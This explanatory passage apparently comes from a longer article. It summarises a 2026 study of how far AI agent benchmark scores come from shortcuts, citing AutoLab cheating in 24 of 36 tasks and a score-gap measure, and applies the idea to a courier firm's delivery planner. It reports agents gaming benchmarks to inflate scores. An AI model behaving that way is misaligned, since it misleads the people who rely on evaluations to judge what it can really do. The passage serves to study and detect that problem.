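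In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask three questions that a simple count does not separate: whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether that raised the score. Results varied widely across 2,385 recorded runs from 15 collections of tasks. AutoLab was among the worst, with evidence of shortcuts and cheating in 24 of 36 tasks. In one of these, an agent that had to design an efficient way to sort numbers wrote down the best published design and got full marks. The software had no bug, and looking up a known solution would be good practice in most jobs.

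They measure the effect as

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

where the first score is the one the agent got with the shortcut and the second is its score on the same task without it. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and in the cases where they could make the comparison, G was between 0.45 and 1.00. The shortcut therefore accounted for a large part of the score, and sometimes for all of it.

The courier firm could apply the same test to its planner without knowing how many flaws its software has. It could ask a sample of customers when their parcels arrived and compare their answers with the log. If the log shows an average of 24 minutes and the customers' answers average 31, the planner's score is seven minutes better than its actual performance, whether the cause is a security flaw, the 255-minute bug or a rule about cancelled deliveries.
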